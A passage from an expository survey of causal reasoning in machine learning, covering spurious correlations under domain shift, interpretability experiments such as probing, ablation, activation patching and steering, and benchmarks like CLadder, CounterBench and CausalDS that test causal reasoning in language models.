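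Good average accuracy in a new domain can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for groups of cases where models that did better in the original domain did worse in the new one. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models for chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a model has avoided misleading cues, though these results don't show how often a typical group of patients is affected, because the researchers looked specifically for groups where the ranking reversed.

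Causal knowledge may also be more useful for constructing features than for deciding which ones to discard. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to construct new features from existing ones. When the researchers changed the inputs but left the causal mechanisms intact, its performance fell only a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based systems. On census data from other states and a later year, it kept 91% to 95% of its original performance. The census result is more informative because the first test suits causal methods by design.

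### Predicting in a new domain and choosing an action

A model that transfers well can still be wrong about the effect of an action. Health insurance may help predict diabetes in a new population, but cancelling people's insurance would not prevent the disease. The pneumonia models could stay accurate at any hospital with the same treatment practices and still be dangerous to use for deciding which patients to send home. Nastl and Hardt name predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a task where causal methods might show an advantage.

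In the school example, the wrong slope gives the better forecast. The line fitted to schools A and B has a slope of −0.72 and predicts a mark of 54 at 30 hours of study, close to school C's average of 50. A line with the true slope of +1, drawn through the average point of schools A and B, predicts 80. The fitted line does better because long hours are a sign of hard exams in school C too. But a student in school C who took −0.72 as the effect of an hour's study and cut ten hours would expect to gain about seven marks and would instead lose ten.

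## Experiments that change concepts inside a network

The student who cut ten hours of study mistook a correlation for a causal effect. Researchers can make the same mistake about a neural network if they find internal activations that accompany some behaviour in the network's output and assume that those activations cause it.

Experiments are much easier to run on neural networks than in medicine or education. Researchers can record every activation, set any of them to an exact value, and run the network on the same input with and without the change, whereas they can't observe the same patient at the same moment with and without a drug. But it is hard to know what the activations stand for, because each layer of a language model produces thousands of unlabelled numbers for every word.

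### Probing, ablation, patching and steering

A probe is a simple classifier. Researchers train it on a network's activations from examples with and without a concept, such as true and false sentences, and then test it on new examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers looked for information such as sentence length and grammatical categories.

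A probe can find a concept that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network forecasts storms from an exact pressure reading alone. A probe could predict a barometer needle's position from the network's activations with 90% accuracy, because the needle matches the pressure on 90% of days, even though the network never receives the needle's position. A network may also receive information about a concept and carry it from layer to layer without using it for its task.

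Ablation tests whether a network uses a feature by removing it. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, the simplest version removes the part of h that lies along v:

$$h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. They removed the direction that separates its average representation of text from its average representation of images while the model answered text-only questions. At the layer where the effect was largest, accuracy at following a route on a grid fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on true-or-false logic rose by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a similar model without image training, lowered accuracy by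 only 2 points.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe a version called causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations in one part of the network and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

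$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If restoring one part raised the probability to 0.462, its tracing effect would be 0.5.

Steering adds a direction v to the activations h, rather than removing or copying one. The result is h + av, where a is the strength of the change. Researchers often use a probe's direction for v, assuming that the direction that best detects a concept also changes it best.

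### Why the best probe may steer poorly

An example with just two activations, h₁ and h₂, shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose h₁ is on average 1 higher for true sentences than for false ones, while h₂ has the same average for both. Within each class, each activation has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. If the activations follow bell curves, the best linear probe multiplies the mean difference Δμ by the inverse of the within-class covariance Σ:

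$$\Delta\mu=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w\propto\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The probe's score is h₁ − 0.8h₂. It includes h₂ because the two activations share much of their noise. If h₂ is unusually high, h₁ is probably high too, for reasons unrelated to truth, and subtracting 0.8h₂ corrects for this. The average gap between true and false sentences stays at 1, but the variance within each class falls from 1 to 0.36, so the AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

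A push of length 1 along the probe's direction raises h₁ by 0.78 and lowers h₂ by 0.62, although true and false sentences don't differ in h₂ on average. If the later layers use only h₁ to distinguish true sentences from false ones, this push has 22% less effect than an equally long push along the mean difference. The change in h₂ may also disturb something unrelated.

The geometry alone doesn't determine which direction steers better, so researchers have to test this on real models. For example, if the later layers compute h₁ − 0.8h₂, pushing along the probe's direction has 28% more effect than pushing along the mean difference.

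### Detecting and steering in three language models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the probe and the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

I is the identity matrix, and the direction depends less on the covariance as λ increases. In the two-activation example, λ = 0 gives (1, −0.8), λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4) and λ = 9 gives (1, −0.08). To compare models, Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of τ, the average variance of an activation within a class.

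They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Stronger steering changes more of the model's behavior, so a direction could seem better just because it disturbs the model more. They therefore compared all directions at steering strengths that produced the same side effect, measured by how much steering changed the model's next-word probabilities on neutral sentences.

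Detection worked best near λ = τ, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, and was much worse at the mean difference (0.60 to 0.89). Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. When the comparison was repeated at ten depths in each model, steering worked best with directions nearer the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of LLaMA, where steering along the mean difference had no effect.

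How much the choice of direction matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21% to 64% as much effect on the model's preference for true answers as steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better. But the probes used whole passages of reviews, while the steering prompts used only their opening words. When both used the same texts, the in-between direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, although the best directions for steering were still closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection.

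A simple calculation supports the geometric explanation. If only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour, the angles between directions and the size of the side effects should predict the steering results. The calculation correctly predicted where steering worked best in all six combinations of model and concept, though it underestimated the strength of some in-between directions.

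Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether directions from one model work in another. They fitted a linear map M from the activations of model A to those of model B, using neutral text, and another map in reverse. Probes and steering directions need different conversions:

$$\delta_B=M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A,\qquad w_B=M_{B\to A}^{\top}\,w_A$$

Here δ is a push and w is a set of probe weights. If every activation in B is ten times the matching one in A, a push of 1 in A becomes 10 in B, but a probe weight of 1 in A becomes 0.1 in B.

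A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the transferred probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. This suggests that the models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is weak. The comparisons all involve the same three models, the maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, and nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

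### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, some parts of it may matter much more than others. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements after being told to answer incorrectly. They divided the model's activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

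They ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings. They then removed different sets of 16 features and measured how often the answer changed:

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
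| Contribute most to the probe's score, given how active they are | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Model's answer most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features closest to the probe's direction moved the probe's score three times as much as those high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Removing 54 features high in both rankings changed up to 27% of answers. On statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used for the rankings, the gap in answers changed was narrower, at 12.2% for features high in both rankings and 8.5% for those high only in the probe's ranking.

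Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction did affect behaviour. The first row of the table also shows that a probe can help find influential features if researchers account for how active each one is. Picking features by direction alone failed because a feature aligned with the probe has little effect if it is rarely active.

It is less clear that the influential features represent truth. When the researchers removed the 16 features that were high in both rankings, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These features might encode whether a statement is true, or just make the answer "True" more likely. The study mainly used one model and one layer, so the percentages may not hold for others.

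### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

A direction that steers well in one sentence may do nothing in the next. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this by dividing the effect of a small push v into three factors. Let r be 1 for every word that expresses the concept and 0 for all other words. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in activations into changes in the model's score for each possible next word. If p is the current probability of each word, the change in the concept's total probability is approximately:

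$$\underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\times\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\times\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its probability. Capacity measures how much the push changes the scores. Shafran and Geva found that each model's output was sensitive to the equivalent of only about 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand.

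Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept's words already are. If their total probability is q, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is one half but only 0.01 when q is one in 10,000. Similarly, the student reminders had little effect on students who were almost certain not to apply. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to words already among the most likely 2.5%.

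Alignment measures whether the push raises the scores of the concept's words rather than others. In one example, the model read "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and the researchers pushed it towards "green". Pushing at the earlier word "green" had 3.2 times as much effect as pushing at the last word, mainly because alignment was 0.88 at "green" and 0.14 at the last word. The best direction for a concept also varied so much between texts that a direction from one text, when used on a second, had at most 40% of the alignment of the second text's own best direction.

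Shafran and Geva tested the three factors on four models and 50 concepts. Steering had 84% less effect when capacity was low, and 95% less when responsiveness was low, than when all three factors were high. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept.

They used this result to build causal probes, which can use only the 128 directions with the highest capacity. Across the models, these improved median steering performance by 29% over ordinary probes, with gains from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma. Median accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. An ordinary probe therefore gets most of its accuracy from information that is also available in directions that affect the output. But the causal probes often did no better at steering than the mean difference, which is simpler to calculate.

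### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing, which shows where restoring activations brings back a fact, also shows where to edit that fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. They measured each fact's tracing effect at several layers, then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer.

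The tracing results barely helped predict which edits would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect.

One reason is that ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and using other editing methods, where success varied much more. Tracing still explained at most an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variation. It helped most when the edit used the same noisy input as the tracing, which made the two tasks as similar as possible.

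Their explanation is that each layer adds information to what earlier layers have produced, so an edit at one layer can override a fact that other layers supply. Tracing finds where the information normally passes through the network, while editing depends on where a change can replace it, and knowing one location may not help much in finding the other. The experiments covered two fairly small models and simple facts in short English sentences, so larger models might behave differently.

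### Othello-GPT

The strongest evidence that a network uses a concept comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, without the state of the board or the rules.

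The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Nonlinear probes on an untrained network were wrong about 25% of the time, so training had added a lot of information about the board.

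*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from the list of moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely answers this by showing that linear probes work if they label each disc as the current player's or the opponent's. A disc's colour depends on both that label and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes using the new labels are 90.8% accurate after the first layer and 99.5% accurate in the later ones.

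To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. For 1,000 positions that could occur in a game, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board without the change to the activations and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. For 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

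The impossible positions are especially informative because the network could not have learned from any game which moves follow them. The edits are also much more specific than a push towards truth or positive sentiment, since we can work out exactly which squares each one should make legal. *Emergent Linear Representations* got the same kind of control by adding simple vectors to the activations.

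This doesn't contradict the finding by Vafa and colleagues that such networks lose some details of the board, because the edits tested only details that affect which moves are legal. The network may also rely on more than one mechanism, since *Emergent Linear Representations* found hints that several circuits predict legal moves near the end of a game. Othello is an unusually favourable case because researchers know the true state of the board at every move, whereas they have no similar record of what a language model should represent when it reads a news article.

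### Causal abstraction

The Othello experiment compares a network with a simpler causal model, in which the moves determine the board and the board determines the legal moves. Causal abstraction generalizes this comparison. Researchers write down a structural causal model with a few meaningful variables and match each variable to part of the network's activations. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

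The usual test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first calculates S, the sum of the first two. Researchers run it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. They copy the activations matched to S from the second run, where S is 9, into the first, where the last number is 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 12. In general, if N is the network, M is the causal model, and x and x′ are two inputs, the test is whether:

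$$N\big(x\mid do(h_S=h_S(x'))\big)=M\big(x\mid do(S=S(x'))\big)$$

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the causal model's. This test is stricter than checking whether steering moves behaviour in the right direction, because the causal model predicts the exact output for every pair.

One objection is that the way researchers match variables to activations can itself perform the computation they attribute to the network. Take the raw input to the adding network, before the network has calculated anything. We can describe the inputs a, b and c equally well by a + b, a − b and c. For 1, 2 and 3, these are 3, −1 and 3. Replacing the first value with 9, from the other run, and converting back gives 4, 5 and 3, which any network that adds correctly will turn into 12. The test succeeds even though the network has not yet added the first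 two numbers at the point where we intervene.

This is similar to the objection about nonlinear probes, and researchers usually respond in a similar way, by allowing only simple matches, such as linear ones. That excludes many artificial matches, but the one above is already linear. Checking whether a and b can still change separately, as they can in the raw input, would help, but it can't settle every case, because a network might calculate the sum and also keep the original numbers.

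Different causal models can also pass the same test. At the raw input, the hypothesis that the network adds the first two numbers first does no better than the one that it adds the last two first. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should state which explanations their experiments can't tell apart. In their view, showing that a set of components affects behaviour on the tested prompts doesn't show that it is the only such set.

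Copying some activations from one run into another can also produce combinations that never occur naturally. The network may then respond through connections that play no part in its ordinary behaviour. Othello-GPT's predictions followed the rules even for impossible boards, which makes this less likely there, but researchers can't assume the same of other networks.

### Why steering can work without the concept

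Steering shows that the added vector affects the output, but the vector may not represent the concept that researchers had in mind. For example, suppose the storm forecaster that receives only the pressure outputs 0.1 + 0.7z, where z is an activation that is 1 when pressure is low and 0 otherwise. A researcher who wants a vector for the needle to steer the forecaster compares its activations on days when the needle falls and days when it stays up. The average of z is 0.79 when the needle falls and 0.05 when it stays up, so the "needle vector" adds about 0.75 to z.

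Adding this vector on a high-pressure day raises the forecast from 0.10 to 0.62. The steering works well even though the network has no representation of the needle, because pressure differed between the two groups of days and the vector therefore contains it. Similarly, if the positive reviews in a dataset are mostly about restaurants and the negative ones mostly about airlines, a "sentiment" vector will also contain the topic. Examples that differ only in the concept avoid this mixing, but for abstract concepts such as truth, it is hard to know what else differs.

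An edit can also create a behaviour by changing a part of the network that normally has little to do with it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated an experiment that had steered a language model towards truthful answers by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the parts that move information between words. These were the heads where probes best separated true from false answers. At first the choice of heads seemed to matter, because steering with mean differences worked much better at these heads than at 16 random ones.

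Wang and Veitch then used training to find the most effective edit for each set of heads. The best edits at the random heads were often as good as those at the chosen heads, and nearly as good as retraining all the heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Editing any one of five was enough, although none of the five had separated true from false answers well. The original difference probably arose because the probes and the steering vectors came from the same activations, so heads where the probe did badly also had noisy vectors. The study covers only one model and one concept, but it shows that an effective edit need not be where the network normally represents the concept.

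A push in a random direction can even have the intended effect. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards saying "I don't know". This corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of their wrong answers to questions they could sometimes get right. Random directions with the same side effect corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so the corrections are not good evidence that steering helped the models to recall the facts. Right and wrong answers to these questions were probably about equally likely, so almost any disturbance could change the answer.

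A network can also use a concept even when an attempt to steer it fails. When Li and colleagues changed a disc in Othello-GPT's representation of the board at one layer, the next layer restored it, because the network could still compute the true board from the earlier moves. They got their best results by repeating the edit over five layers. If they had stopped after one, they might have concluded that the network didn't use its board representation.

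## Tests of causal reasoning in language models

Most tests of causal reasoning in language models measure only the answers, unlike the experiments on activations. A correct answer can come from reasoning, but also from a memorised fact or a pattern in the wording of the questions.

### Causal parrots and passive learners

Text is full of causal statements. A language model that has read that moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather can answer a question about that intervention by repeating the sentence. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) conjectures that this is how language models succeed at causal questions. It describes a "meta SCM", a structural causal model whose variables encode causal facts about other such models. One variable could encode "pressure moves the needle", for example. A language model can learn which statements tend to follow questions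 about barometers, much as a forecaster learns how often storms follow a fallen needle. On this view, the model recites causal knowledge without doing causal inference. The paper's tests suggested that the models of the time were poor even at reciting it.

Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) took a milder position in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*. They thought models could already use existing causal knowledge to answer questions, like a panel of experts from many fields, but could not yet discover new knowledge or support high-stakes decisions that need precision.

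Other early results were more encouraging. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, report that Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found GPT models better than earlier methods at counterfactual questions. Zhao, Yan and Hu consider that test too simple to show robust reasoning, because each question typically states one event and asks what would have happened without it. They also report that GPT models often inferred causes where there were none, possibly because writers mark causes with words like "therefore" but rarely point out that two events are unrelated. Qwen models made the opposite error, sometimes refusing to infer a cause even when the text gave enough evidence.

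Text also records how people find causes. A model might read thousands of online discussions in which someone replaces one part of a broken machine at a time until it works. It could learn the method and apply it to a machine that nobody has written about. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that agents and language models can learn such strategies from passive data, particularly with explanations, and use them when they can act. This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because a report of an experiment already contains information about an intervention. The paper does not argue that passive learning is as good as active learning, and it notes that confounding remains a problem and that its environments relied on simplifying assumptions.

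Problems with invented variables can help distinguish these two views, because a model that only repeats facts should fail on them, while one that has learned a method should still be able to apply it.

### What a CLadder question tests

CLadder, released by Zhijing Jin and colleagues in 2023, is a program that generates such problems. It starts with a causal graph and a question from one of Pearl's three rungs, calculates the answer, and translates the problem into English (*Causality for Natural Language Processing*, 2025). According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), the test is meant to require both extracting the causal information from the text and applying causal inference to it.

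A question in this style might describe a barometer whose needle and the occurrence of storms are both affected by air pressure, while the needle itself affects nothing. Storms might follow 66% of days when the needle falls and 13% of other days. The question is whether pushing the needle down would make a storm more likely. The correct answer is "no", because the needle has no effect on storms in the graph, although someone looking only at the percentages might answer "yes".

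Recent models that reason step by step answer more than 90% of CLadder questions correctly. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested whether that score requires causal reasoning. They generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the text. These included the question's length, its first, second and last probabilities, and whether it contained words such as "increase". The forest had no representation of the causal graph but answered 87% of the questions correctly.

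It could do this because the generator leaves patterns in the questions. In many questions about average treatment effects, for example, comparing the first two probabilities is enough to get the right answer. This is the correct calculation if there is no confounder, but it also gives the right answer to questions that list as many as seven probabilities. In questions about collider bias, the answer is always "no" if the question asks whether one variable affects another, and always "yes" if it asks whether the variable does *not* affect the other.

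| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, answering directly | GPT-5.5, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |

Clarke and colleagues conclude that language models most likely learned the generator's patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. Copies are widely available, and the team cites other researchers who saw the model o4-mini produce CLadder-style output without being asked. The team also showed that exposure would raise scores by training four open models on CLadder. The models scored between 52% and 64% before training, and all exceeded 94% after 16,000 examples.

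The results for individual question types fit this explanation less well. The collider rule is the easiest pattern to learn, but GPT-5.5 did little better than guessing on collider questions when it answered directly. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, reached only 69.7% on them even with reasoning. On deterministic counterfactuals, where fixed rules decide what would have happened, the forest did no better than guessing, but GPT-5.5 with reasoning was right 94% of the time. The models could have learned subtler patterns that the forest missed, but the patterns Clarke and colleagues identified do not explain the 94% score.

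### Deleting the graph and the numbers

Clarke and colleagues also removed information that a formal calculation needs. Deleting the causal graph, the background conditions or both lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, so CLadder evidently doesn't test whether a model reads the graph.

The models may still have been reasoning about causes. The questions used familiar stories, so a model could often guess the missing graph from background knowledge. It could also find clues in the remaining numbers. If a question lists storm rates for each combination of needle position and pressure, and how often pressure is low, the obvious use for those figures is back-door adjustment.

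The researchers then deleted the first probability, the second probability, or all the probabilities. They expected accuracy to fall to 50%, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above that. A sensible guesser would achieve part of this margin. Suppose a question compares recovery rates with and without a drug, and each rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Someone who learns only that 90% recovered with the drug should guess that it helped, and will be right 90% of the time. Averaged over all possible rates, such guesses are right 75% of the time.

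Some questions can be answered without the probabilities. For example, if a treatment and an outcome are independent causes of a third variable, the treatment has no effect on the outcome. For other questions, the generator often fixes the direction of the effect within each story, so a model can guess the answer from common sense or from having seen the story before.

GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time. These questions required combining several probabilities into an overall rate, and GPT-5.2 got 75% of that type right when answering directly and 99% with reasoning. Direct answers therefore seem to be an unreliable measure of what the model can work out when it reasons first.

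### Why CounterBench scores disagree

Models that had learned causal reasoning, and not just CLadder's patterns, should also do well on a similar test. Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions about invented events. In a shortened example, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog causes Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would occur without Nuv. The answer is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs and causes Wrox.

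The commercial models that Clarke and colleagues tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. But the score depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions:

| Model | Instructions | Source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answer directly | Chen and colleagues | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | Write out the graph and the formal question first | Chen and colleagues | 75.8% |
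| GPT-4o | Follow worked examples and check each step | Chen and colleagues | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o | Answer in one word | Clarke and colleagues | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Answer in one word | Clarke and colleagues | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | Answer in one word | Clarke and colleagues | 50.3% |

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-5.5 on CounterBench, where it scored 83.6%. The six frontier models in the comparison all scored between 76.7% and 85.7%, so the near-chance results can't mean that these models are unable to answer the questions.

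A habit of answering "no" would explain these results, because exactly half the correct answers are "no" and a model that always says "no" scores 50%. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, asked directly, gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. The wording encourages this habit, because people who hear that Nuv causes a chain of events usually assume that the chain won't happen without Nuv. To get the expected answers, a model has to treat each sentence as a complete logical rule. For example, "not Druk causes Plog" means that Plog happens whenever Druk doesn't. The worked examples translate such sentences into AND, OR and NOT, so part of the improvement may come from their explaining this convention. Two doctoral students who had received practice examples and guidelines got 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions.

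This doesn't fully explain why GPT-5.5 stayed at 50% when it could reason before giving its one-word answer. The same model got 94% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which have a similar form. It seems more likely to have read the rules differently than to have lost the ability, but confirming this would require looking at its reasoning on the questions it got wrong.

The random forest's score is also puzzling because Clarke and colleagues describe it as transferring from CLadder, where the forest was at chance on the most similar type of question. One possible clue is that an outcome can usually still occur after its first cause is removed only if some rule contains "not" or "or", and the forest could detect both words. Since the forest scored 79% using superficial features, a high score on CounterBench isn't proof of causal reasoning either.

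The results are also some evidence against the idea that frontier models learned CLadder's patterns. After training on 4,000 CLadder examples, the four open models improved on CounterBench from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. If GPT-5.5 had learned the same patterns, it should have shown some of the same improvement.

### Grading more than the final answer

Wang and colleagues wrote 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted, because yes-or-no questions can't show how a model reached its answer. Another language model marks the answers. Half of the score depends on how well an answer covers the mechanisms and consequences listed in a marking guide, and the other half is the share of causal links that the marker judges to be clearly stated in the answer. GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.6 out of 100.

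That score is hard to interpret as a measure of causal understanding. Its second half measures whether an answer spells out its links, but not whether they are true. The test's ranking of the six models also closely matched a general index of AI ability (rank correlation 0.94, against 0.37 for CounterBench), so the test may mostly measure how good a model is overall.

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's answers are consistent. The model answers a question, changes one of the facts and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match. On school mathematics problems, most of the small open models tested were more accurate than consistent, which may be a sign of memorised answers. On questions about short computer programs, they were generally more consistent than accurate. However, the model can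 see its first answer while writing the third, so it could copy the first. A match also doesn't show that the middle answer was right.

### Fresh problems with data

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates a new causal graph, story and dataset for each problem instead of using fixed templates. A language model writes the story, and an audit checks it against the graph. The model taking the test can write and run code. It may have to answer a question about the graph, estimate an effect from noisy data, or report that the effect is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the kind provided would not determine it.

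In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the soil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The subsidy is an instrument, meaning that it changes the treatment (irrigation) and affects the outcome (erosion) only through the treatment. The gene variants in the HDL studies were also instruments.

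An instrument may identify a treatment's average effect only among those whose treatment it changes. Suppose subsidies go to randomly chosen farms, and as a result the share that irrigate rises from 20% to 50% and average erosion rises by 0.3 tons per hectare. If the subsidy never discourages irrigation, its effect comes entirely from the 30% of farms that it persuades, so irrigation adds an average of 1 ton per hectare on those farms. The data don't show what irrigation would do on the half of farms that never irrigate. Estimating the average effect over all farms therefore requires a further assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect everywhere.

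Leban and colleagues tested twelve models three times on two exams. The realistic exam had 100 tasks with a mix of problems based on real datasets, and the hard exam had 200 tasks with more difficult causal questions and noisier data. The table shows how often six of the models passed the binary tasks, which include decisions about whether to decline to answer:

| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
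|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

The realistic exam had only about 34 binary tasks, so each is worth about 3 points. Safety refusals also lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score on that exam. For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues excluded problems that triggered such refusals.

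All twelve models recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, usually because the story contained an instrument. Researchers often make the extra assumptions that would justify such a claim, so some of these errors may reflect ordinary statistical practice. But the problem was wider, since even models that answered nearly every identifiable question correctly declined only about half of those with no identifiable answer.

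The models were also too confident in their numerical estimates. Ranges that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so less often. In three quarters of the misses, the range was centred in the right place but too narrow. This is why GPT-6 Astra came fourth overall on the hard exam, despite passing the most binary tasks, while GLM 5.3 came first.

Memorised facts can't easily explain these results, because the graphs and data are new and changing only the story and variable names made little difference. A model could still be following a textbook procedure for deciding whether an effect is identifiable, but applying that procedure to a new case is more than repeating a causal fact. The exams mostly don't test whether a model could find the graph for itself, since the story describes it.

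### Language models as experimenters

Corr2Cause tests models on that harder task. The model reads which variables are correlated or independent and must decide whether a particular causal claim necessarily follows. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false claims and missed ones. A smaller model reached 92.0 after training on the task, but other researchers found that models trained this way fail when the variables are renamed.

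Roy and Parbhoo offer a mathematical explanation. Let s be the score that a model gives to an answer y to question x, and let δ measure how far apart its internal descriptions of the right answer, y⁺, and the wrong one, y⁻, are. If B limits the size of the model's weights and κ limits the size of the descriptions, then:

$$s(x,y^+)-s(x,y^-)\le B\kappa\sqrt{2\delta}$$

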